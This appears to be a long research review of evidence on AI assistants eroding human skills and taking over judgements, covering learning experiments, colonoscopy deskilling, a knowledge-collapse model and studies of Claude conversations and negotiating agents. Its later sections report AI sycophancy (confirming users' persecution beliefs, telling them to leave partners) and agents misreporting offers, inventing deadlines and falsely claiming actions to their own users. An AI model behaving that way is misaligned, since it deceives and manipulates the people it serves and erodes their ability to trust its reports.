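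Unlike the others, whom AI harmed, the Middlebury students probably benefited because they were trying to learn. Their instructions said that learning was the main task and that assessments would follow, and their pay depended on how they did. About 61% of those who used AI worked with it as a tutor, and only 9% mainly had it do the writing. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% mainly asked for answers. The Middlebury students also used some of the time they saved on writing to read and search, whereas someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem moves on to the next one. The few who had AI do the writing submitted better essays on the first day, but had no advantage a week later when they wrote alone.

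Even people who want to learn may sometimes learn less when they use an assistant. Fan reports that in a trial with 120 people by André Barcaui, those who studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who studied in the traditional way. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it, though they had again chosen to use the help rather than being assigned it.

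The best-known study in this area is one of the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues used EEG to record electrical activity in the brains of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with neither. ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and Margondai and colleagues report that 83% of them couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written. They also remained less engaged when they later wrote without ChatGPT, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people were left by that session. In a published comment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) object to the small sample, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in the results, and question whether other researchers could reproduce the analysis. Even if the results are correct, they mostly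 show that people's brains do less when ChatGPT does the writing, which doesn't necessarily mean that people become less able to write on their own.

### Is AI different from a calculator?

Parents and teachers once had the same worries about calculators. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, and both found that calculators improved students' skills at mathematical operations and problem solving. However, Hembree and Dessart (1986), which covered 79 classroom studies, also found that sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils in the fourth grade, at about age nine. Ellington (2003), which covered 54, found clear gains when students also had the calculator in the test, and mixed results, but no harm, when they didn't.

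There is also reassuring evidence about technology in general. Benge and Scullin (2025) pooled 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is strong evidence against the view that saving mental labour always makes people less able.

It is much less informative about assistants. People whose memory is failing may give up their computers, which would produce the same pattern even if computers did nothing for the mind. Older adults also learned to read, write and argue long before they had smartphones, so these studies can't detect never-skilling. And a person can lose a particular skill, such as writing a persuasive letter, without becoming cognitively impaired, so a dementia screening wouldn't detect the loss.

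Not all earlier tools were harmless. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory than people who used it less, and the habitual users' memory also declined more steeply over three years. Scientific American describes a 2018 study in which accountants who had relied on automated, non-AI software for more than a decade had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

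The usual reply to the calculator comparison is that AI takes over the reasoning itself. For example, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) write in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* that a student can paste a word problem into a chatbot without reading it.

They are right about what a chatbot can do, but that doesn't establish that it harms skills more than a calculator would. Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments can't show this either, because GPT-5 was doing work that a cheap calculator with a fraction key can do. Testing whether AI is worse would have required a third group with calculators. Their reading experiment fits the reply better, because a calculator can't work out how one author would answer another, and the effect on solving was about twice as large as in the better of the two fraction experiments.

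Rismanchian and colleagues have more direct evidence from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that millions of American students use. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things around on the screen. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, students spent less and less time on word problems relative to graph problems. Over nearly three years, this relative time fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students, and only 9% among middle school students. There was no detectable change among ten-year-olds.

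In supervised college placement tests, students didn't get quicker at word problems, as they should have if they had simply become faster at solving them. Their odds of answering a word problem correctly also fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a question that 60% of students used to get right, that would mean about 53%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain unless students were using AI.

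This is good evidence that something has gone wrong with how students learn from word problems, but weaker evidence of how large the problem is. The result for supervised tests rests on 6,698 answers, and the fall in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI, and they measured study time in one group of students but analysed tests from another. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS. The team believes calculators caused no such decline, but nobody has comparable records from when calculators arrived in schools.

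So the reply is probably right that assistants can do a kind of damage that calculators can't. But an assistant takes over the reasoning only if people let it, and most of the Middlebury students didn't. Also, a teacher could put the classroom calculators away, while a student alone at home with a chatbot has to decide when to stop using it.

### What nobody has measured

No study has measured what years of daily use do to the same people. The ALEKS data cover nearly three years, but they compare successive groups of students. Barcaui's participants took their test after 45 days. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes, and they say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with use. The experiments so far are compatible with an effect of 0.2 that disappears overnight and hardly matters, or one that adds up day after day and does serious harm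 within a year.

Fan argues that no existing finding supports a claim about whether relying on AI makes people across the whole population less able on their own. AI companies have records of millions of conversations but don't know what their users can do alone. Researchers who test people without AI have had at most about 1,000 participants. Fan proposes linking consenting users' conversation records to their results on regular tests without AI, and randomly varying whether the assistant gives them answers, hints or feedback.

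An experiment over several years would also need a control group willing to avoid AI for that long. Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping people from using it for an hour. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next one, despite firmer warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment service and checked the screen recordings, while Liu and colleagues only asked people not to cheat.

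All the experiments here used chatbots, which require a person to ask something. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to harm learning more, because people using them don't have to think about what to ask. A woman whose agent answers her mail before she sees it gets no practice answering it. The closest studies of skills people use every day at work follow doctors who perform colonoscopies, and they cover only months.

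We also don't know how quickly people recover. None of these experiments gave the AI group a few hours of practice afterwards to see whether they caught up. They probably would catch up on fractions. Someone who has let an assistant handle every difficult conversation since the age of 12 may have much more to learn. The oldest people who could have done that with ChatGPT are now 16.

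## Do experienced professionals and whole professions lose expertise?

A doctor with 25 years of practice has more skill to lose than someone doing fractions for ten minutes, but skills practiced that long may also be harder to lose. In a survey of US health workers that Scientific American reported in June 2026, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best evidence on whether they are right is mixed and comes from one medical procedure.

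### Colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist draws a camera back through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer if nobody removes them. AI can scan the video and mark suspicious areas. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

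*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Once introduced, the system was switched on for some days and off for others on a random schedule. Detection without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, and adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't shrink the gap. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

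The random schedule makes AI days comparable with non-AI days, but it doesn't make the period before AI was introduced comparable with the period after. A lot else changed that winter, and the before-and-after comparison can't separate those changes from the effect of AI. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, and for over a third of all patients the researchers didn't know the reason for the referral. Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, suspects in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the adjustment left some of these differences in place. The study also has no record of how long the doctors spent looking, as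 Zhou points out, and doctors in a hurry find less whatever their skill.

One of the study's results also makes it look likely that the later patients were different. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is lower than the 28.4% they found before they had AI, though chance could explain that difference. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, we'd expect detection rates to drop both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI may partly be making up for skill the doctors lost by using it, and that trials that found large gains from AI may have compared it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

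The fall was also much larger among the five women doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, from 25.2% to 22.4%. By a rough calculation, the women account for two-thirds of the missing detections. They had started well above the men, and unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even without a loss of skill.

Margondai and colleagues find a genuine loss of skill hard to reconcile with the study's secondary measures, which didn't fall significantly. But the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is close to the 21% drop in the detection rate. Their objection is weaker than it sounds because the average is just a noisier measure. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, was almost unchanged (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), but these are so rare that the study could have missed quite a large change.

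### A trial in Norway

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) was a better-planned test. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp (any growth, not only an adenoma) of at least 5 mm.

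| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, their results were not clearly better or worse than before, once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each procedure. The rise to 36.3% was partly because the doctors with low rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results barely changed. Allowing for chance, the true change for them could plausibly be anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely.

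The trial therefore doesn't support the earlier result, but it doesn't refute it either, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them, whereas the Polish doctors still had it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be real but temporary. In that case, the Polish doctors probably became less attentive rather than less able. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, think doctors may redirect their attention, for instance from scanning every frame to making sure they have pointed the camera at the blind spots.

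In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, summarised by Pedersen and colleagues, doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. This casts some doubt on the idea of a temporary loss, but three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could have hidden a loss.

The Norwegian trial may also have missed an effect. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it, in which case it shouldn't have eroded their skill. The trial also didn't count polyps under 5 mm, so it couldn't detect a loss confined to those. Taken together, the studies make it plausible that experienced doctors look less carefully while they are used to having AI, but don't establish that they lose the ability to look carefully.

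### What pilots forget

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. Margondai and colleagues cite research by Casner and others (2014), which found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact. However, the pilots were worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next, and their minds wandered more. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, the Polish researchers cite a study in which heavy automation had reduced manual skill too.

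It makes sense that diagnostic skill would decline first. Unlike watching an autopilot, flying by hand requires a pilot to know what the aircraft is doing from moment to moment. When the autopilot disconnects, a pilot may still have good manual flying skills, but she has to work out what is happening before she can use them.

Most office work is more like diagnosis than flying. A lawyer whose AI assistant reviews all her contracts will still be able to write a clause, but she may stop noticing when one is missing. The software engineers who learned a new tool with AI similarly fell furthest behind on questions about finding faults.

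### Where would the next experts come from?

Today's experts learned by doing work that AI now does. A junior lawyer who checks 500 dull contracts learns how contracts can go wrong. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue that people acquire an ability by trying, failing and revising, and that studying the finished product can't replace this. Juniors also learn from the people they work with. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane, who studies technology and work, says that AI lets senior engineers work faster but can harm younger ones, who benefit from collaborating with experts.

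A firm can foresee the loss of expertise and still decide not to train anyone. Suppose an accounting firm pays a junior $50,000 a year and uses $10,000 of a senior's time each year to supervise him. His work is worth $60,000 a year, so training him has no net cost, and after three years he is an expert. If AI becomes able to do the same work for $5,000 a year, training him costs the firm $55,000 a year more than using AI, or $165,000 over three years.

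Once trained, an expert earns his employer $20,000 a year more than his salary. Over a 30-year career that comes to $600,000, so employers as a group should want him trained. But if he leaves after five years, the firm that trained him has gained only $100,000, which is $65,000 less than it spent on his training. It would do better to hire experts whom other firms have trained. If every firm reasons this way, no one trains replacements for the experts who retire.

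The trainee could bear some of the cost. In this example, the firm breaks even if he accepts about $28,000 a year while he trains, and medical students already pay to learn. A shortage of experts would also raise their salaries, which would make low starting pay easier to accept. But then only people who can afford three years of low pay would become accountants, and a shortage would take years to appear and more years to fix.

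The damage could spread beyond these firms. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a model by Ide (2025) in which firms that automate entry-level tasks can lower long-run growth. In the model, novices learn unwritten know-how by working with experts, which they can't do if nobody hires them.

The evidence from medicine is more reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though it studied only six doctors. The less experienced Norwegians didn't get worse, although some might have been expected to improve over those months anyway. In both cases, however, the trainees still did the whole procedure and the AI only pointed things out, whereas a junior accountant whose work the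 AI has taken over gets no practice.

Whether the firm is being short-sighted depends on how soon AI can do the senior work too. If the AI Futures Project is right that this could happen in the next few years, people who start training now may never be needed as experts. If the panel that expects AI to outperform professionals around 2050 is right, employers will need those people for decades.

### When everybody relies on AI

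Acemoglu and colleagues worry about knowledge that a whole community shares. Take a programmer who tracks down a rare bug. She mainly wants her own system to work again, but if she posts the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, thousands of strangers can use it. With an AI agent that fixes the bug for her, she has nothing to post. Their model turns this into mathematics, starting from four assumptions:

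1. A good decision needs both general knowledge (how a disease works) and knowledge of the particular case (this patient's symptoms). Knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge.
2. The effort of learning produces both kinds at once. Each person's addition to general knowledge is too small to benefit her noticeably, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work.
3. The world keeps changing, so general knowledge goes out of date.
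4. AI supplies knowledge of the case and adds nothing to general knowledge.

In the simplest version, where general knowledge is also worthless on its own, each person chooses her effort to maximise

payoff = p(X) × p(Y) − cost of effort

X is the community's stock of general knowledge, and Y is what she knows about her own case from her own effort and the AI. The function p gives the chance of being right, which rises more slowly as knowledge grows. If the AI already makes Y high, more effort adds little to p(Y), so she sensibly does less. Because the two chances multiply, effort is also worth less when X is low.

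The stock then changes from one period to the next:

next X = 1 ÷ (s + 1 ÷ (X + C))

C is what everyone's effort adds, and s measures how fast the world changes. If s is 0.1 and C is 5, a stock of 5 stays at 5, because 1 ÷ (0.1 + 1/10) = 5. If AI leads people to halve their effort, C falls to 2.5. The stock first drops to 4.3, and would settle at about 3.9 if effort stayed at that level. But a smaller stock makes effort less worthwhile, so people cut back again and the stock falls further.

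How far this decline goes depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If the elasticity of effort is 2, a 10% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by 19%. If it is 5, effort falls by 41%. Below an elasticity of 4, the stock of knowledge shrinks but settles at some positive level. Above 4, there is a tipping point, and if a community's stock falls below it, the stock declines towards zero. The community's libraries would still exist, but their contents would be out of date. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy the stock declines towards zero wherever it starts.

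In the model, each person is better off using the AI, given what everyone else does, but the harm falls on people who come later. Moderately accurate AI can leave the community better off in the long run because better decisions outweigh the lost knowledge, but very accurate AI leaves it worse off, even when the elasticity is below 4.

The credibility of this prediction depends mostly on the model's assumptions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that nobody has measured the elasticity, which determines whether the model predicts erosion or collapse. An elasticity of four seems high for people with exams to pass and professional standards to meet. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, which published the model, acknowledges that compulsory training can keep erosion from turning into collapse.

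The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is already false in mathematics, where AI has proved theorems that people couldn't. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to allow for this. If AI adds some knowledge, the stock of general knowledge never reaches zero, but more accurate AI advice still lowers it. They expect AI to add the most knowledge in fields where a computer can check the answer. Medicine is harder, because somebody has to find out whether the treatment works on patients.

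The first assumption also seems too strong. A patient can benefit from the right pill without knowing any pharmacology. Somebody had to discover that the pill works, but that could be a few thousand professional researchers, who have reasons to keep working that the model leaves out. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and thinks including them would change its results on stability. Older people who remember how things work could slow a decline, but they could stop it only if younger people were learning from them.

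The best real-world evidence comes from Stack Overflow. Kallel and El Louadi cite research that found the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to similar sites, in the six months after ChatGPT came out. The model predicts this decline, but the decline doesn't prove that knowledge shrank. Programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company documents, and some of the missing questions had probably been answered already. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they learn, which would undermine the model's main argument.

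In the model, the best policy for a community at risk of collapse is to suspend AI advice until knowledge recovers, then permanently keep the advice less accurate than it could be. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible, and a doctor would probably struggle to explain it to a patient. They prefer the model's other remedy, which is to get better at collecting and sharing what people find out. This helps in every version of the model.

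### When losing a skill does no harm

Communications of the ACM notes that gunpowder put archers out of work and the printing press did the same to copyists. Hardly anyone today is worse off for being unable to do either job. Even when a skill is still useful, not everyone needs to keep it. Most riders can't shoe a horse, but they manage because a few farriers can.

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that losing practice at part of a job becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the machine is missing, working badly or misleading them. A copyist's skill can safely be lost, because a book can wait if the press breaks down, but a pilot has to stay good at diagnosing faults because she will need that skill within seconds. Some skills also matter because they help people learn others. Even if nobody needs a junior to check contracts by hand, doing so could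 still be how people learn to negotiate them.

Even a harmful loss of skill can be worth accepting if patients as a group benefit. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, where AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. Suppose AI adds 8 percentage points to detection when it is on, about the average in randomised trials, and detection falls 6 points below its original level when AI is off, as the Polish study suggests. Patients as a group then gain if AI is on for more than 43% of procedures. But if the doctors working without AI in those trials had already lost 6 points, the gain over their original level is only 2 points, and AI has to be on for more than 75% of procedures.

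A hospital that never switches off its AI passes either test, as long as it can count on always having the AI. The accountants' loss of skill in routine tasks mattered only once their software was gone.

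## Do assistants take over people's judgements and choices?

People can keep all their skills and still let an assistant decide what they believe, what matters to them and what they do next. Tests of skill, such as solving fractions or performing colonoscopies, can't detect this because they measure only what people can do. So researchers have analysed people's conversations with assistants, interviewed users about who is in charge, and had AI agents bargain for them.

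### 1.5 million conversations

The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used AI to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion. Finally, software grouped similar cases and summarised each group, so the researchers could see patterns without reading anyone's messages.

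A belief is distorted if it has become less accurate. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

A value judgement is distorted when it isn't really the person's own. Users asked Claude whether they had been wrong in a quarrel, or whether a partner loved them. Without asking what they wanted from a relationship, Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave, and they accepted its judgement.

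Distorted actions are ones that don't fit the person's own values. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, including emojis, and specify how many hours to wait before sending them. They seem to have sent the messages almost unchanged, and then came back for the next one.

The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 found the potential for each kind.

| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
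|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Actions have the highest rate of moderate cases and the lowest rate of severe ones, probably because of how the two levels are defined. Regularly handing over single important decisions counts as moderate, while a severe rating requires handing over many decisions in different parts of life.

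The potential for distortion varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The figure was under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An assistant that people used mainly for personal advice would therefore probably have much higher average rates than Claude.

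Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which tend to accompany distortions but are not distortions. Severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200, and severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500. Extreme deference, which included some users calling Claude "Master", appeared in 1 in 3,900. Potential for distortion was more common in conversations where these factors were more severe.

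### Potential and harm

These rates measure the potential for harm because a transcript rarely contains enough to establish actual harm. If Claude tells a woman to leave her husband and she leaves, it may have talked her out of a marriage she wanted, or it may have told her what she had known for years. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential for harm to the power of a doctor, who controls which drugs a patient can get and shapes what the patient believes about his illness. Every doctor could override a patient's wishes, but that doesn't mean most do. In their scheme, deferring to someone isn't a distortion in itself.

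They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, and no signs of distorted value judgements. By a rough calculation, that is one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, and one in 50 of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted actions.

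Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message a week later may never tell Claude. But AI may not have caused the harm in some of these cases. Users said "it wasn't me" about messages Claude had drafted, but people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study has no comparison group.

Low rates can still affect many people. At 100 million conversations a day, which is probably conservative for the most popular assistants, the rates for severe cases would mean about 76,000 conversations a day with potential for distorted beliefs, 48,000 for value judgements and 17,000 for actions. This assumes that other assistants behave like Claude and that people use them for the same things, which nobody has checked.

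The number of people involved is harder to estimate, because the study looked at conversations one at a time and couldn't follow anyone from one to the next. If every conversation carried the same 1 in 1,300 risk, more than half of people who have three conversations a day, or about 1,100 a year, would have one with severe potential for distorted beliefs within a year. The true share is probably much smaller, because the risk is almost certainly concentrated in people who keep returning with the same fears, and those people probably have many such conversations each.

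The severe rates are also so low that small errors matter. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1 in 2,600 conversations as severe for beliefs, half of the severe cases it found would be mistakes. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a weak test. On a four-level scale, a rater who called everything "mild" would pass it for every conversation that wasn't severe. Some of the "authority" cases were mistakes, in which users wanted Claude to call *them* "Master". Some real cases were probably missed too, because the first screening lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

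Potential for distortion seems to be increasing. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. People talked more about personal topics, but the share also rose within those topics. Anthropic had released new models shortly before the sharp rise, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating it. Better models could even produce such a rise by reducing complaints about broken code, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

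### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of the truth. In the conversations that could have distorted users' beliefs, sycophancy was the most common cause, and assistants rarely made things up outright. Usually, a user looked for confirmation, got it, and built on it.

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings, so if users enjoy hearing that they are right, training can reward agreement. Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A developer that relies on ratings will therefore find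 out when users regret a message they sent, but not when they have come to believe a conspiracy theory.

To test whether training rewards distortion, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 conversations that invited it and had Claude answer each one 32 times. They then used a preference model, a system that scores answers during training, to pick the best answer to each. The chosen answers were about as distorting as the average answer. So this part of Claude's training probably didn't make the problem much worse, but it didn't solve it either.

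Anthropic reports that each generation of its models has been less sycophantic than the last, but doesn't think ending sycophancy would be enough. Users often ask questions like "what should I do?", and an assistant could give a blunt, honest answer and still be making the decision for them.

It isn't obvious what an assistant should do instead. A friend who answers every request for advice with "what do *you* think?" isn't being a good friend. In the experiment with the preference model, a direct answer to a question about values counted as distorting. The AI grader sometimes passed one answer and failed another with identical advice, only because the first added something like "but you know best". Those words may remind a person that the decision is hers, but she has still heard the same advice.

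Unlike transcripts, an experiment can establish that a conversation changed people's values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults gave advice on a series of dilemmas and answered questionnaires about their values. For one dilemma, most were randomly assigned to talk it over first with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed AI-written answer. The conversations shifted people's priorities towards a more personal focus, but only temporarily. Since the comparison group also read an AI's answer, the effect came from the conversation and not just from seeing AI advice. A temporary shift matters less, unless the person has already acted on it or has another such conversation the next day.

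### Feeling in control

Many heavy users of assistants would be surprised to hear that they had lost control. Beacock and colleagues interviewed daily users, whose use of AI seemed to depend more on their feeling of having gained agency than on the AI's accuracy. An American medical student found that a chatbot had invented a key figure in its investment advice. He laughed it off and became no more cautious, because he had never expected the chatbot to be reliable.

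Another participant, whom the study calls Angela, had lost a parent and was estranged from her family and friends. She used her chatbot as a nutritionist, adviser and "big sister", and said her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". She credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired.

Claude Opus 4.5 would probably have rated Angela's conversations high for vulnerability, attachment and dependence, and perhaps for distorted value judgements as well. She said they transformed her life for the better. Both could be right, depending on what her partner and manager were really like, which neither a transcript nor an interview with Angela can show. Beacock and colleagues found the largest perceived gains among people with unstable lives and little support, much the same circumstances in which Sharma and colleagues found the most potential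 for harm.

Confidence mattered too. A woman with a lot of self-doubt got caught in a cycle of having ChatGPT revise her work emails, convinced that its version must be better than hers. A confident salesman switched to another chatbot when the first one got stuck.

Professionals can also misjudge how much they decide. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI in hiring. Almost all said they made the decisions and the AI did the low-level work. But that work included writing the job description, interview questions and scoring sheet, and summarising the interviews. One recruiter passed AI summaries on to the hiring manager and said people very rarely checked them against the transcript. Another used an AI agent to screen résumés and said she could "almost blindly" move the 15% it approved to an interview. She still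 felt in control, because she was responsible for the result and the agent did only what she told it to.

The clearest case came from a director of recruitment who insisted that his team didn't use AI to make real decisions. His team had scored candidates on an AI-written sheet without noticing that one criterion, about seventh on the list, shouldn't have been there.

An AI assistant can change who gets a job by adding a criterion, even if the recruiter still makes the final decision. Suppose two candidates score 40 and 38 out of 60 on the six criteria the recruiter wanted. The AI adds a seventh, on which they score 4 and 8 out of 10, so their totals become 44 and 46. The recruiter always hires the candidate with the higher total, so she now hires the second candidate instead of the first.

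The interviews don't establish how often this happens. Surati and colleagues found most of their 22 participants by contacting 560 people on LinkedIn, and they didn't compare hiring decisions made with and without AI. Even before AI, recruiters copied some of their criteria from old job descriptions, and hiring managers relied on summaries that a recruiter had written in a hurry.

Still, the interviews are a good reason not to treat a feeling of control as evidence of control. The recruiters felt in control because they made the final decision and would get the blame. Both would still be true if the AI had written every criterion, so the recruiters could lose control and still feel they had it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) similarly argues that having the final choice of whether to use an AI-written message or document doesn't by itself give a person control over what it does.

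### Agents that bargain

An agent that buys or negotiates for people makes many small choices they never see. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for under ten minutes each about what they would sell, what they might buy and how they wanted to bargain. Their agents then traded for a week without consulting them and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

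Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, it randomly gave each person a strong or a weak model. Agents using the strong model completed about two more deals each and sold the same item for $3.64 more on average, compared with a median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with the strong model and $38 with the weak one.

People hardly noticed the difference, and rated the deals equally fair whichever model had made them. Of the 28 people who'd had each model once, 17 preferred the strong one's results and 11 the weak one's, a split that could easily be chance. They had seen the results of all the versions before answering, which a real customer never would. But a few dollars on a second-hand item is easy to miss, and a buyer and seller can both be happy with $38 for a broken bike. The participants were also volunteers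 trading with their colleagues. If the same percentage gap appeared in the price of a house, more owners might notice, although they would still have nothing to compare the price with.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had each participant write their own instructions for an AI agent buying a used Toyota and for another selling it. Participants could test the instructions as often as they liked. The seller could get $18,000 for the car elsewhere, and the buyer could get one elsewhere for $22,000, so a deal at $20,000 was worth $2,000 to each. Neither gained anything without a deal. Other participants bargained over the same car directly with each other.

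In this experiment, the agents' results varied at least as much as those of the people who bargained for themselves, although *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that relying on the same few models could make people's behaviour more uniform. The results depended heavily on who had written the instructions. The writers' measured characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about these characteristics.

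So people influenced what their agents achieved, but not necessarily in ways they chose. Everyone had the same goal, to make as much money as possible, so the differences in results reflect how well people turned that goal into instructions, not different wishes. Imas and colleagues call this ability "machine fluency". Someone who is bad at it gets worse deals than she wanted and may never find out why.

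The two experiments' results seem to conflict on how much instructions matter. In Anthropic's experiment, telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference, but the choice of model did. In the used-car experiment, instructions mattered a lot and better models made little difference. This is probably because the car buyers wrote a full strategy, whereas Anthropic's employees gave a few remarks to an interviewer and Claude worked out the rest. People who give their agent few instructions leave most of the choices to the model.

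Staying involved helps, but it also has problems. For *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations. In some, an agent worked alone from a written description of the user's wishes, and in others it could consult a user, played by another AI. Agents that could consult a user earned 13.7% more for their side on average. The gain was 7.0% when the user gave advice only at the start, and it disappeared when the user said only "I'll leave it to you".

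However, in 14.3% of the games with a user, the agent misled or pressured the user it was working for. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Others invented a deadline or said they had sent a counteroffer when they hadn't. This happened about as often in good deals as in bad ones, so a user can't detect it from the price. Real people may behave differently from the simulated users, but they would also have to rely on the agent's description of a deal when it asks for their approval.

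### Lawyers, brokers and secretaries

People have always handed over choices like these. A house seller lets an estate agent do the haggling, and few people who hire a lawyer read every clause she drafts. A good secretary decides which letters her employer sees, so she has as much hidden influence as the recruiters' AI. We don't usually think that people who delegate like this have lost control of their lives. They chose what they wanted and who should get it for them, then spent the time they saved on something they cared about more.

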